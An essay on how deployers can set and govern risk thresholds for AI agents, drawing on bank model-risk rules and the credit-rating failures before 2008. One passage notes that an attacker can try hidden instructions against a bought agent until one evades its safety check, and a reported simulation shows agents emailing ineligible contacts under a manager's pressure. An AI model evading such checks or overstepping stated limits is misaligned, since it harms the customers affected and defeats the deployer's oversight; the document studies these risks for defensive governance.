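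Supervisors in other countries have been less willing to exclude AI. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority has applied its principles on model risk since May 2024 to banks that use their own models to calculate capital. The principles count a method as a model even if its output is qualitative, and a bank must satisfy itself that a vendor's model has been validated to the bank's own standards. Canada's supervisor published a guideline in September 2025, effective May 2027, that expressly includes AI and also covers vendors' models. The Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines in November 2025 that include generative AI, agents and AI bought from third parties. All three approaches, like the American one, leave the financial firm responsible for a tool it bought. They differ mainly in not excluding agents for being new.

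### A bank that buys a credit score

The older guidance works well when a bank buys a credit-scoring model. The vendor supplies a score for each applicant, and the bank sets the minimum score for a loan.

Suppose a small bank makes $600 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses $5,400 on one that the borrower doesn't. If *p* is the chance of default, lending is worthwhile when

5,400*p* < 600(1 − *p*), which means *p* < 600 / 6,000, or 10%.

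This is the same calculation used to set an agent's block threshold, with lost profit in place of the harm from a needless refusal. The vendor provides a table showing how often borrowers with each score have defaulted, and the bank checks it against its own past borrowers.

| Score | Default rate in the vendor's data | Default rate among the bank's borrowers | Average profit per loan at the bank's rate |
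|---|---|---|---|
| 640–659 | 12% | 16% | −$360 |
| 660–679 | 9% | 12% | −$120 |
| 680–699 | 6.5% | 8.5% | $90 |
| 700–719 | 4.5% | 6% | $240 |

The vendor's figures support lending to anyone who scores at least 660, but the bank's own figures support a cut-off of 680. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance if the bank has enough loans. For example, with 1,000 loans in the 660–679 band, the bank would expect about 90 defaults at the vendor's rate, but it saw 120.

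The bank has corrected for the vendor's data without learning how the model works. It needed only a score that ranks applicants sensibly, a cut-off it could move, and a record of who repaid. A more cautious bank could set the cut-off at 700, and a bolder one could accept some losses to gain customers. The vendor wouldn't have to change anything.

The bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, which is a well-known gap in its evidence. It can therefore tell when its cut-off is too low much more easily than when it is too high.

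### The same bank buys an agent

Suppose the bank buys an agent that closes duplicate and abandoned accounts. A wrong closure costs $2,000 on average in compensation and staff time, and asking an employee to check an account first costs $20. If the employee always catches the mistake, the agent should ask whenever the chance of a wrong closure is above 20/2,000, or 1%.

The bank can work out this number as easily as it worked out the 10% for loans, but it has nowhere to enter it. The agent either closes an account or asks, and gives no probability. The bank therefore can't apply its own cut-off, as it could with a score, or even tell whether the agent's cut-off for asking is 1% or 10%.

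Sensitivity analysis recovers some of this. The bank can invent a series of accounts that look steadily more abandoned, with an older last login, then returned letters, then a disconnected telephone number, and see where the agent stops asking and starts closing accounts. It should present them exactly as real accounts appear, because Buchanan and Foster found that a change of layout alone could alter some models' risk tolerance. The test shows roughly where the vendor has set the limit for this kind of account. It doesn't let the bank move the limit, but the bank can send certain accounts to an employee regardless of the agent's decision, such as all those with more than $500 in them. The 2026 guidance calls this kind of adjustment to a vendor model's output an "overlay".

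A second difficulty is that an agent's vendor may change the product overnight. Scoring companies usually sell a new version as a separate product, so a bank can keep the old one until it has tested the new one. Anthropic, for example, changed Claude Code's default for some unattended runs and reversed the change 17 days later. A bank that reviewed its agent once a year would probably have missed both. For agents, the 2011 rule that a bank should validate every material change is therefore more useful than the 2011 minimum of one review a year, but a bank can follow that rule only if it knows that something has changed.

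Outcomes are even harder to observe. A lender can easily recognise a borrower who stops paying, usually within a year or two, but a wrongly closed account looks the same as a rightly closed one until the customer comes back, perhaps three years later.

Suppose 10,000 accounts come up for closure each year, 50 of them belong to customers who still want them, and the agent wrongly closes 5% of those 50. That is an average of 2.5 wrong closures a year. If an update doubles the error rate on those accounts to 10%, the average rises to five. But even at the old rate, about one year in nine would have five or more by chance, so the bank couldn't be confident that anything had changed. This assumes that every wrong closure is discovered within the year, which is far too optimistic.

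Checking closures at random doesn't help much either. At the old rate, about one closure in 4,000 is wrong. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than that, employees would have to investigate about 12,000 closures in a row without finding a mistake, and the agent closes fewer than that in a year.

Invented cases are much more efficient because the bank can make all of them dangerous. If it submits 200 accounts that the agent should leave open and the agent closes ten, the miss rate is probably between 3% and 9%. The bank would need about 430 cases for each version to have an 80% chance of noticing that an update had doubled the miss rate from 5% to 10%. It would need fewer if it ran the same cases on both versions. Someone at the bank could write the cases in a few weeks. Invented accounts may be easier to judge than real ones, so the bank should base them on past mistakes where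 it can.

| Step in the 2011 guidance | Bought credit score | Bought agent |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the cut-off | The bank picks a score | The vendor picks it; the bank can add limits around it |
| Obtain the vendor's evidence | Default rates by score | Error rates, if the vendor publishes them |
| Test before use | Past borrowers | Mostly invented cases |
| Test after an update | The bank can wait before switching | Possible only if the bank knows about the update |
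| Compare with real outcomes | Defaults, within a year or two | Weak, because many mistakes stay hidden |
| Independent challenge | Works | Works, but reviewers have less to examine |

Most of the steps still apply in some form, but the bank can no longer choose the cut-off and loses the steady supply of outcomes it could use to correct the vendor's figures. It can still test the model, but testing depends more on the vendor's cooperation. A ban on benchmarking like the one in Salesforce's contract would hinder the most useful test. A bank should settle the testing terms before it signs, while the vendor still wants the sale.

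### Logging versions and replaying decisions

In *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, Aldridge and Krawciw (2026) argue that validation at fixed intervals fails for systems that keep changing. They want financial firms to record the vendor's model and its exact version every time the system makes a decision. If wrong closures start to rise in March, the bank can then see whether a new version arrived in February or its customers have changed.

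As well as the agent's model, the log would have to record the model that runs its automated check, the instructions for both models and the default settings, because all of these affect the agent's behaviour and the vendor can change any of them alone. In Claude Code, for example, the customer can't always choose the checking model. A log that recorded only the agent's model would not show when the check became looser. A vendor that wants to keep its instructions secret could still number each version.

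A log does not prevent harm or show whether a new version is better. For that, Aldridge and Krawciw propose "replay access", in which the vendor lets the customer rerun old cases on the recorded version, changing only one input. The customer sees only the decisions, so the vendor's code and weights stay private.

They tested the idea on a simulated trading system, whose behaviour they changed at step 300. Their monitor calculated how much worse each decision turned out than the one the system would have made if it had known the true costs in advance. It raised an alarm when this figure rose far above its normal level. With replay, the alarm came 7 steps after the change. Without it, the monitor had to estimate the figure from past costs and decisions, and the alarm took 55 steps.

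That comparison somewhat overstates replay's advantage. When they repeated the simulation with other settings and random numbers, replay took between 4 and 11 steps on average and the other method took about three times as long, which is still a large difference. However, they also chose how big a change the monitor had to detect, and a real vendor's update might be subtler.

A second simulation shows what a bank can miss if it watches only totals. After an update, a fraud model starts wrongly refusing more customers from one group. The operator adjusts the model so that it refuses the same share of transactions as before, about 12%. Wrongful refusals rise from 11% to 25% of that group's legitimate transactions and fall to 5% of everyone else's. Neither the overall refusal rate nor the losses from fraud change enough to raise an alarm in the 200 batches of transactions after the update, but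 a measure of how far the wrong decisions are from the borderline raises one after 13 batches. A deployer that tracks only how many of an agent's actions the check blocks could miss the same kind of change.

These monitors need data on what each decision eventually cost. Fraud losses become clear within weeks, but the cost of a wrongly closed account may not. For the bank's agent, replay in practice means running the same invented cases on the old and new versions and reviewing every case where the answers differ. This requires the vendor to keep the old version available for a while, which costs money, though many vendors could probably manage a month.

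### Limits the bank can set for itself

Aldridge and Krawciw also propose that the bank set its own limit, independent of the vendor's threshold, on the largest action the agent may take alone. Anything larger goes to a person. A second limit applies to the total over a period, because many small actions can add up to a large loss. They describe both limits as expressions of the bank's risk tolerance. They want someone outside the team that runs the agent to approve them, which applies effective challenge to a setting the bank controls.

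For example, the bank might let its agent close accounts that hold up to $500 each, with a maximum of $20,000 in total each week. Even if the vendor has set the hidden threshold badly or changes something overnight, the agent can't close accounts holding more than $20,000 in total before an employee reviews its work. The bank's board can understand and approve that limit without any figures from the vendor.

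A limit based on account balance is cruder than a cut-off score, since the agent treats a doubtful $400 account exactly as it did before. The balance is also a poor measure of harm to the customer. Closing an account with $30 in it could make somebody's rent payment fail, so the bank would have to add a rule for accounts with regular payments. For actions without an obvious price, Aldridge and Krawciw suggest that the firm write its own severity scale and use it to score them. The bank, unlike the vendor, knows enough about its customers to write one.

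## What went wrong when investors relied on credit ratings

A bank that sets its own limits on an AI agent decides for itself how much risk to take. Before the 2008 financial crisis, many investors in effect left that decision to credit rating agencies, which grade how likely borrowers are to repay. The agencies' grades for mortgage securities turned out to be badly wrong, and because so many investors had used the same grades, they got into trouble at the same time.

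### How ratings replaced investors' own limits

The three large rating agencies are Standard & Poor's (S&P), Moody's and Fitch. On the scale that S&P and Fitch use, the best grade is AAA, and BBB− or higher is "investment grade". *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) reproduces Fitch's estimates of the chance that a corporate bond will default within ten years, which are 0.19% for a bond rated AAA, 3.74% for BBB and 27.67% for B.

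An investor can use credit ratings to express a risk tolerance. If a pension fund's board will accept about a one-in-500 chance of default over ten years, it can tell its managers to buy only AAA bonds, and nobody at the fund has to estimate a probability. But the fund's risk then depends on how the agency assigns its ratings. If the agency starts giving AAA to bonds with a 5% chance of default, a fund that buys them takes about 25 times as much risk as before, even though its board hasn't changed the rule.

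Governments did much the same. From 1936, American banks could not buy bonds that the rating manuals classed as speculative. From 2001, a bank needed $1.60 of its own capital for every $100 it held in AAA securities made from pooled loans, $8 for BBB and $16 for BB. For most home mortgages, it needed $4. A bank could therefore sell its mortgages, buy AAA securities made from very similar mortgages, and need 60% less capital.

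Many pension funds and money market funds could hold only top-rated securities under their own rules. The official American inquiry found that some investors had to use ratings whether they trusted them or not (reprinted in *Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission report* on the finance blog Calculated Risk, 2011).

### Who paid for the ratings

The agencies were paid by the banks and companies whose securities they rated. An issuer that disliked one agency's rating could try another agency. The three agencies' combined revenue rose from under $3 billion in 2002 to over $6 billion in 2007, mostly because of complex securities, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. In an internal email from April 2007, an analyst at one agency wrote of a deal that "it could be structured by cows and we would rate it".

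This conflict of interest was worse for complex securities than for ordinary bonds. A company that issues a bond every few years has little power over a rating agency, but a few investment banks were bringing the agencies a large share of their business. A committee of central bankers had concluded in 2005 that the conflict was no worse for complex securities, because the agencies had reputations to protect.

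Who paid the agencies doesn't explain every error, though. In 2008 Moody's admitted that a bug in one of its models had caused it to give AAA ratings to billions of dollars of securities. An agency paid by investors could have had the same bug.

### What the models assumed

The complex securities were hard to rate because their safety depended on whether many loans would fail together. Coval and colleagues explain this with two $1 bonds, each with a 10% chance of default. A bank pools them and sells two $1 claims on the pool. The junior claim absorbs the first default, so the senior claim fails only if both bonds default. If the defaults are independent, the senior claim has a 1% chance of failing. If the bonds always default together, that chance is 10%, and the senior claim is no safer than a single bond.

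Real pools held hundreds or thousands of loans, and banks often pooled the claims on these pools a second time. Coval and colleagues simulated both stages. They started with 40 pools of 100 bonds, each bond with a 5% chance of default within five years, and divided each pool into junior, middle and senior slices. They then combined the 40 middle slices into a new pool and divided it the same way. The table shows the rating each slice would deserve if one assumption were wrong.

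| Slice | As assumed | Default correlation 40%, not 20% | Default chance 7.5%, not 5% | Default chance 10%, not 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior, first pooling | AAA | A range | AAA | A range |
| Middle, first pooling | BBB range | BB range | B range | CCC range |
| Senior, second pooling | AAA | AAA | AAA | AAA |
| Middle, second pooling | AAA | B range | BBB range | Below the scale |

If the bonds' chance of default is 7.5% instead of 5%, their ratings hardly change, but the middle slice of the second pooling falls from AAA to the BBB range. At 10%, that slice loses half of its expected payoff. Senior slices hold up much better, so the danger was greatest in twice-pooled securities. Securities that contained other pooled securities grew from 2.6% of this market by value in 1998 to 55% in 2006.

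The assumptions were even weaker for mortgages, because falling house prices hurt borrowers in many places at once and subprime lending (to people with weak credit records) was too new to have much of a history. On a conference call in March 2007, Fitch told the investment firm First Pacific Advisors that its model assumed house prices would rise by a low or mid single-digit percentage each year. When First Pacific asked what would happen if prices stayed flat for a long time, Fitch said the model would start to break down. Fitch also said that if prices fell by 1% to 2% for a long time, the model would break down completely and the damage might reach the AA or AAA slices.

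### Why investors stopped checking

First Pacific got that information by asking a few questions, but most investors did not ask. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that major firms and investors "blindly relied" on the agencies. Citigroup's chief executive told the commission that a huge holding of highly rated mortgage securities would "not in any way have excited my attention".

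Relying on ratings was reasonable for some investors. A small pension fund can't model thousands of mortgages, and ratings exist so that one firm can do the analysis for everyone. Large banks had less excuse because they could do more of their own analysis. Many AAA mortgage securities also paid more than AAA corporate bonds, which should have prompted investors to ask what extra risk they were taking.

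The rating agencies called their ratings opinions and told readers not to base investment decisions on them, much as agent vendors disclaim responsibility for results. When the Justice Department sued S&P in 2013 for misleading investors about its independence and objectivity, S&P replied that its claims to both were "puffery", boasts that no reasonable buyer takes literally. The judge let the case continue, and S&P settled in 2015 for $1.375 billion.

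### How wrong the ratings were

Moody's alone rated $4.7 trillion of mortgage securities between 2000 and 2007, according to *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*, a preliminary staff paper from the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. The Commission's final report says that Moody's gave nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities its top rating, triple-A, in those years. Only six private American companies had that rating in early 2010. Of the mortgage securities rated triple-A in 2006, 83% were later downgraded.

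AAA securities made from American mortgages without government backing lost far less than the downgrades suggest. They had lost 2.3% on average by the end of 2013, according to Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig's *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008* (2018). That is still more than twenty times what Fitch's default rates imply for an AAA bond, assuming that a default destroys half of the bond's value. Twice-pooled securities did much worse, as the simulation would predict. Merrill Lynch arranged 30 AAA slices of them in 2007, and 27 fell to junk grades.

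Investigators disagree about how much to blame the agencies for the crisis. HousingWire's *Credit ratings agencies a 'key cause' of the financial crisis* says that a bipartisan Senate report called inaccurate AAA ratings "a key cause". According to Rusch's *Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission Issues Final Report*, the Commission's majority said that the crisis could not have happened without the agencies, but four of the ten members dissented from the report. A safer claim is that the ratings made it much easier for investors to hold too much of the same risk.

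### The Rembrandt notes

Few investors recovered money from a rating agency in court, but some Australian town councils did. Their case depended on one number that the agency had not checked.

In 2006 the Dutch bank ABN AMRO created "constant proportion debt obligations" and sold them in Australia as Rembrandt notes. The notes earned income by insuring other investors against defaults by about 250 large companies, and they lost value whenever the market price of that insurance rose. The amount insured could reach fifteen times the money invested. After a loss, the notes' formula generally increased the amount insured to try to recover the money. If the notes' value fell to about a tenth of what investors had paid, the notes stopped providing insurance and investors kept whatever was left.

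To rate the notes, S&P had to assume how much the price of default insurance would fluctuate. It used ABN AMRO's volatility figure of 15% a year without calculating its own, and gave the notes its AAA rating. The actual figure from recent market data was about 28%, which S&P could easily have calculated.

The difference in volatility mattered because the notes were so highly leveraged. Suppose the insurance costs 0.40% a year, and a rise of 0.01 percentage points in that price costs the notes 0.045% of the amount they insure. If volatility is 15%, the price typically moves by 0.06 percentage points in a year. When the amount insured is fifteen times what investors put in, a rise of that size costs them about 4% of their money. If volatility is 28%, a typical rise costs them nearly 8%.

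Thirteen councils in New South Wales bought notes from the firm Local Government Financial Services between November 2006 and June 2007. The notes later fell to less than 10% of their purchase price, according to the UNSW Centre for Law, Markets and Regulation's *Federal Court Awards Damages in Decision Against Credit Rating Agency*. The lawyers Douglas-Henry, Saunders and Hans (2012) estimated the councils' losses at A$30 million.

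In *Bathurst Regional Council v Local Government Financial Services* (2012), Justice Jayne Jagot of Australia's Federal Court held the bank, the rating agency S&P and the seller liable, and divided the councils' damages equally among them. *Australian Federal Court Paves the Way for Actions against Financial Product* (2012), by the law firm Jones Day, called it the first known decision of its kind in the common law world. Three appeal judges unanimously upheld the ruling against S&P in 2014, according to the firm's *Rating Agency Liability to Investors Upheld by Australian Federal Court of Appeals* (2014).

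S&P had no contract or dealings with the councils. But it knew that ABN AMRO wanted the rating to sell the notes, and it let the bank print the rating in its marketing material, as Mondaq's *Rating agency's duty of care to investors upheld in Australia* explains. The councils could not realistically check the rating themselves. S&P's liability was also limited, because only people who bought these notes could sue, and only for what they lost on them.

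S&P's disclaimers told investors not to rely on the rating, but they didn't protect S&P because ABN AMRO had paid for the rating so that investors would rely on it. An AAA rating also implied that S&P had reasonable grounds for its opinion, and the judge found that it had none. S&P was not liable merely for being wrong, but it could not adopt the seller's figure unchecked and present the result as its own careful judgement. The judge also did not accept that the wider crisis was the "real, essential or effective cause" of the councils' losses, in a passage reproduced in North Coast Voices' *In which Standard & Poors, ABN Amro and Local Government Financial Services* (2012).

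Other courts may not go as far. According to the law firm CMS's *Financial lines*, the appeal suggests that a duty is much harder to establish if investors can assess the risk themselves or the product is fairly simple. The law firm HFW contrasts the Australian ruling with a 2011 English case in which a San Marino bank sued Barclays over complex products and the principle of buyer beware prevailed. A large technology company suing over an agent would resemble that bank more than a town council.

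### What the reforms changed

Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American financial reform law of 2010, required federal agencies to remove every reference to credit ratings from their rules and substitute their own standards. Under the OCC's 2012 replacement, a bank that buys a bond must determine for itself that the issuer can meet its commitments. It may consult a rating but can't rely on the rating alone.

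The Financial Stability Board published principles with the same aim in October 2010. It wanted authorities to take ratings out of laws and standards, and it wanted banks and investors to make their own credit assessments. It objected to "mechanistic" reliance, in which a downgrade automatically triggers a sale, because everyone then sells at once. It accepted that small institutions couldn't analyse everything they held, but said they still had to understand what a rating did and didn't cover and disclose how they assessed credit risk.

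Dodd-Frank did little to change the system in which issuers pay for their ratings, as Insurance Journal (2011) observed. It did expose agencies to lawsuits if issuers quoted their ratings in official sale documents. The agencies refused permission, and sales of new asset-backed securities nearly stopped in July 2010 because the rules required those documents to include ratings. The Securities and Exchange Commission then let issuers leave them out. Vendors facing new liability for their agents' settings could similarly withdraw published error rates or a useful feature.

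Reliance on ratings has fallen most in American bank regulation, which no longer uses them to set capital requirements. In 2014 the Financial Stability Board found uneven progress across countries, partly because deleting a reference to ratings is much easier than building something better. European banks still use ratings in some capital calculations. At the end of 2025 the three large agencies accounted for about 93% of outstanding American ratings. That figure measures market concentration, and an investor can use a large agency's rating without relying on it blindly.

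American insurers' capital requirements also still depend heavily on ratings. In November 2025 Colm Kelleher, chair of the bank UBS, warned that insurers were shopping for generous grades from small agencies, and compared this to what happened before 2008. This was one banker's opinion, but insurance regulators had similar concerns. Under a procedure that took effect in January 2026, their analysts can challenge a rating that differs from their own assessment by three or more steps on the scale.

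### How far the comparison with agents holds

The clearest difference between agent vendors and rating agencies is who pays them. A vendor earns its money from the company that uses the agent, so it has no issuer to please. If the councils had been paying S&P, it would have had more reason to question ABN AMRO's figure. But users can also pay for the wrong thing, since they notice needless interruptions long before they notice missed dangers. Independent testing of agents also has the conflict of interest found in credit ratings. Anthropic paid Trajectory Labs to compare Claude Code with a rival's agent, just as issuers pay to have their own products rated.

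Another difference is that an AAA rating was a public statement that a bond was extremely safe, whereas a default is only a setting. The councils won because the rating implied something false. To win on the same ground, a deployer would need to point to a comparable statement, such as a published error rate or a promise in the documentation. Anthropic advises against relying on auto mode in place of careful review for high-stakes infrastructure. That advice might make such a claim harder, because it names a particular use to avoid. S&P's disclaimers did not protect it, but they warned investors against relying on the rating at all.

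The case applies more closely when one company repeats another's figures. For example, a start-up might build a payments agent on a developer's model and, without running any tests, advertise the developer's miss rate as its own. If that figure came from tasks unlike payments, the start-up would be in much the same position as S&P was with the bank's volatility figure. A court might still treat the start-up's business customers as able to look after themselves.

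Legal pressure is weaker for agents. No regulator lowers a company's capital requirements for keeping a vendor's settings, and no pension fund has to buy a particular agent. The nearest equivalent is the EU's rule that deployers of high-risk AI must follow the provider's instructions. Insurers or auditors could create similar pressure if they began to accept "vendor-recommended settings" as proof of reasonable care. Companies would then have a good reason not to choose their own settings, even where the recommended ones suited them badly.

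Credit ratings and error rates can both be unreliable outside the conditions that produced them. Fitch's model assumed that house prices would keep rising, and Anthropic measured its false positive rate on its own employees' work, though Anthropic at least disclosed this. A deployer can test a product on a few hundred invented cases before buying it, but nobody could stage a nationwide fall in house prices to test a rating.

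Agents also give more frequent feedback than mortgages did. For years, rising house prices kept borrowers who couldn't afford their loans from defaulting, so bad mortgages looked good until many of them failed together. If an agent often deletes the wrong files, its users will notice within days. Rare or hidden mistakes are more like the mortgages, because a vendor can collect months of good results before the first serious loss.

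A rating becomes less reliable once people try to game it. The agencies gave banks the software they used to rate pooled securities, so a bank could try different mixtures of loans until one just qualified for AAA. An attacker can likewise buy a popular agent and try different hidden instructions until one gets past the agent's check for them. The check's error rate on ordinary tasks is then a poor guide to how well it will work against that attacker, and an attack that works on one customer may well work on the others.

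### When every customer has the same fault

AI agents can fail together, just as loans can. Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance that their agent fails badly this year. Either each failure would have its own cause, or all of them would come from one fault in a model or setting that the firms share.

| | Separate causes | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given firm fails | 1% | 1% |
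| Average number of failures | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that no firm fails | about 0.004% | 99% |
| Chance that more than 20 fail | about 0.15% | 1% |
| Chance that all 1,000 fail | practically zero | 1% |

A single firm may see no difference, since its own risk is 1% either way, but an insurer would. If each failure costs $100,000, claims average $1 million a year in both cases. With separate causes, $2 million is enough to pay every claim in more than 99.8% of years. With a shared fault, there is a 1% chance each year of claims totalling $100 million. Customers may also suffer more from a shared fault, because they can't switch to a competitor whose agent has failed on the same day.

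*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, by two Federal Reserve economists writing in a personal capacity, works out the mathematics of this. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, give each agent some losses of its own and add a shock that hits every agent using the same model. They then look at the average loss per agent in the worst outcomes. As the number of agents grows, this approaches

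*M* × *p* / (1 − *τ*) + *μ*,

where *M* is each agent's loss from the shared shock, *p* is the chance of the shock, 1 − *τ* is the share of outcomes that counts as "worst", and *μ* is an agent's average loss from its own mistakes. The formula holds if *p* is no larger than 1 − *τ*.

For example, suppose agents lose $50 each on average from their own mistakes, and there is a 0.5% chance of a shared fault that costs every agent $10,000. As the number of agents grows, the average loss per agent in the worst 1% of outcomes approaches $10,000 × 0.5% / 1% + $50, or $5,050. Adding more agents can't reduce the $5,000 that comes from the shared fault, because the fault affects all of them. Without it, the average would fall towards $50, because the agents' separate mistakes average out.

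In a simulation, Nagaraj and Lee calculated the reserve a company would need per agent to cover recoverable losses in 99% of cases. The reserve was $2,245 for a single agent. In a group of 256, it fell to $153 per agent if their failures were independent, but only to $782 if they shared a base model. They chose the numbers for illustration and did not measure real agents, so the fivefold gap shows that a shared base model can raise the reserve, but not by how much in practice.

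They conclude that regulators should limit shared dependence on any single model before something goes wrong, because monitoring can't remove the common risk. For irreversible harm, this conclusion assumes that review can't stop the harmful action. They acknowledge that review can partly replace prevention if it can block some of these actions, and agent products often check an action before it runs. Their argument is stronger when the check shares the agent's fault, for instance because both run on the same model and misread an instruction the same way.

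Using different models has drawbacks too. Suppose half of the 1,000 firms move to a second vendor whose agent has a 2% chance of a shared fault. The average number of failures rises from 10 to 15, but the chance that all the firms fail together drops from 1% to 0.02%. Each firm that moves doubles its own risk, mostly for the benefit of others, so few will do it voluntarily. A single vendor can also fix a fault for everyone at once, which helps if the fault affects a few customers before the rest.

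Nagaraj and Lee show that agents running on different models can still fail together if they copy each other more under stress. Investors in 2008 behaved somewhat like this when they all tried to sell at once.

Letting deployers choose their own block thresholds would reduce some of the shared risk without anyone changing vendor. Suppose the model behind a check estimates a 0.1% chance of harm for a kind of deletion that actually goes wrong half the time. If the vendor has set a 1% threshold for everyone, all 1,000 agents go ahead. If 300 firms have chosen thresholds below 0.1%, their agents stop. Those firms are likely to include the ones with the most to lose, such as Deployer B, whose threshold would be about 0.001%. But if the model estimates the chance of harm at zero, any check that relies on that estimate will allow the deletion at any threshold.

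## Which rules could govern tolerances built into agent products

A deployer can choose a sensible block threshold only if it knows how often the check fails and the vendor lets it choose. Rules could require vendors to publish error rates, offer adjustable settings, warn customers of changes and let them run their own tests. Whoever controls a setting could be liable for it, and independent assessors could check both sides' claims. Some of these rules come from published proposals, and others are inferences from what worked with bank models and what failed with credit ratings.

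### How Singapore divides the duties

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published the first version of its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026 and the current one in May. Under the framework, a company that deploys an agent remains accountable for what the agent does. According to CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*, the framework is a best-practice guide, so companies don't have to follow it.

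IMDA expects contracts to define each party's responsibilities, particularly for security, performance guarantees and data protection. If a contract leaves a gap, the deployer should reconsider whether the deployment meets its risk tolerance. If a vendor's agent lacks controls such as logs of its actions, the deployer should look for another product or use the agent for a narrower task.

This is good advice for a company that can reject a vendor. But large vendors' standard contracts guarantee very little about performance, so a deployer that followed the advice strictly would nearly always find a gap. The framework also calls for deployers to demand information but doesn't require vendors to provide it.

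### Who is able to do the work

A rule is useless if it assigns a job to someone who can't do it. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers who build agent products and asked them to rank risks. The developers prioritized risks that could spoil the agent's work, cause failures in live use or put customers off. Fifteen described limited ownership of risks that came from other teams' components or fell outside what they saw as their job. Twelve said safeguards could make an agent perform worse.

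Ten of the 35 developers had trouble assessing the risks at all. One, whose agent did highly specialised work, couldn't get enough examples from the client to test it on. All 35 worked for one company and had already dealt with agents' risks, so developers elsewhere may give those risks less attention.

Deployers may also have trouble overseeing their agents. Elsayed and Jones (2026), in *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, interviewed ten governance specialists and surveyed 370 executives for Credo AI, which sells AI governance software. The specialists doubted that deployers could oversee every agent, since employees at some companies have created thousands. In the survey, 80.2% of executives rated it critical or highly critical to automatically block actions that break company policy. Few people would object to such blocking in principle, and the figure doesn't show how many needless blocks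 the executives would accept.

Even so, a deployer can change an agent's behaviour considerably just by writing down its limits. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (Voroshilov, 2026) simulated a Hong Kong asset manager with 38 staff and 415 contact records. An agent had to email quarterly results to current clients who were professional investors and had agreed to marketing. In the main comparison, 14 contacts met all three conditions.

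In half of the runs, the instructions stated the conditions in one sentence. In the other half, Voroshilov told the agent only that it helped with client communications and quarterly reporting. A simulated manager then complained up to six times that the agent had reached too few people, but never told it to ignore a condition.

| | Conditions written down | Conditions left out |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the agent searched beyond eligible contacts | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
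| Runs in which it emailed ineligible people | 4 of 15 | 13 of 15 |

A difference in emails this large would occur by chance only about once in 400 tries. In the worst run, the agent emailed 220 people. Voroshilov then repeated the vague version with four controls: a statement of purpose at every turn, a search tool limited to eligible contacts, a log, and a check before each email. The agent contacted no ineligible people in 15 runs. With only the log and the check before each email, it still sent no wrong emails, but in two runs it reached nobody.

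Voroshilov concludes that deployment practice, rather than the model's capability, determines whether an agent complies. The experiment supports the claim about deployment practice but barely tests the one about capability, because a second model was run only twice. Voroshilov also has a commercial interest in AI governance advice.

Experts asked about AI risks in general put more responsibility on developers than on deployers. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 specialists in three rounds and showed them one another's answers between rounds. For most of 24 risks, the specialists rated developers of general-purpose AI and governance bodies as highly or primarily responsible. They gave deployers moderate to high responsibility, and rated users and the public as the most vulnerable. One specialist's reason was that developers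 decide critical parameters such as default settings.

The 24 risks were broad ones such as cyberattacks and unemployment, so these ratings can't show who should choose an invoice agent's payment limit. But they suggest that few specialists would leave everything to the customer.

### Publishing error rates for every setting

One rule could have vendors publish the rates of misses and needless blocks for each setting they offer. Buyers could then compare products on misses as well as on needless blocks, which are much easier to notice. This rule is mainly an inference from the 2011 bank guidance, which required banks to get test results from vendors. Elsayed and Jones propose a related measure, "agent cards", which are standard labels that list an agent's owner, permissions and degree of autonomy and could include up-to-date performance figures.

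A useful label would also include the type of action and the number of test cases. To measure a miss rate of around 5% to within two percentage points, a vendor needs about 460 dangerous cases. To report separate rates for payments, deletions, messages and permission changes, it needs more than 1,800. It would have to run them at every setting, and again after each major update. Running them is fairly cheap, but somebody has to write realistic cases and keep replacing them so that developers can't tune the check to the test.

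The most serious danger is that buyers will treat the published rate as investors treated an AAA rating. A retailer might read "5% missed" as a fact about the product, though the figure came from other companies' invoices. A note on where the cases came from would help, but some buyers won't read it. Even those buyers would be better off than buyers with only a two-week trial.

Detailed results could also show attackers where a check is weakest. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) recommends tiered disclosure for estimates of catastrophic risks. Agent vendors could similarly publish overall rates and give customers the details in confidence.

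### Settings that deployers can adjust within limits

IMDA suggests letting users set the amount above which a purchase needs their approval. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a default that customers can adjust within fixed limits. The idea of using those limits to protect third parties is an inference from the argument that a company can't accept risks on other people's behalf.

In the earlier example of merging customer accounts, a rule that protected shoppers would cap the block threshold at about 1.2%. The retailer could choose any stricter threshold, but not the 20% that suited it best.

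Limits are easiest to adjust when they are amounts of money. IMDA describes a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data privacy company. Before each monthly run, the human resources director authorises access to certain employees' records and a maximum bank transfer equal to base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware blocks anything outside those limits. The director can set these limits without knowing how often the agent makes mistakes.

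Every extra setting costs the vendor money to test and support. The harder problem is that a check often can't identify whose loss is at stake. A table of test data may look just like a table of shoppers' warranties, and a retailer that wants fewer interruptions has a reason to describe both as its own. Somebody also has to estimate the shopper's loss. A vendor that did so alone could lose customers to a laxer competitor, so a regulator or industry body would have to set the limits. It could probably do this well for a few common actions, such as payments and changes to customers' accounts, but not for everything an agent might do.

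### Notice before a default changes

A deployer's test results can go out of date as soon as the vendor changes the product, as Anthropic did with Claude Code's defaults between August and October. Banks that buy credit scores can usually test a new version before they switch to it, which suggests that agent deployers could have a right to be notified of changes and to delay them.

A rule might require a vendor to give 30 days' notice before loosening a check and let customers keep the old setting for 90 days after that. Urgent security fixes, and changes that only make the check stricter, could take effect immediately. The vendor would have to maintain two versions during the 90 days, and its support staff would have to know which one each customer was using.

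Delay can also keep customers on a worse version. Suppose an update would cut the miss rate from 17% to 8%, and a company's agent attempts 20 harmful deletions a year. Waiting 90 days would let through about 0.4 extra deletions on average. Delay should therefore apply only to customers who choose it, since many companies will ignore the notice.

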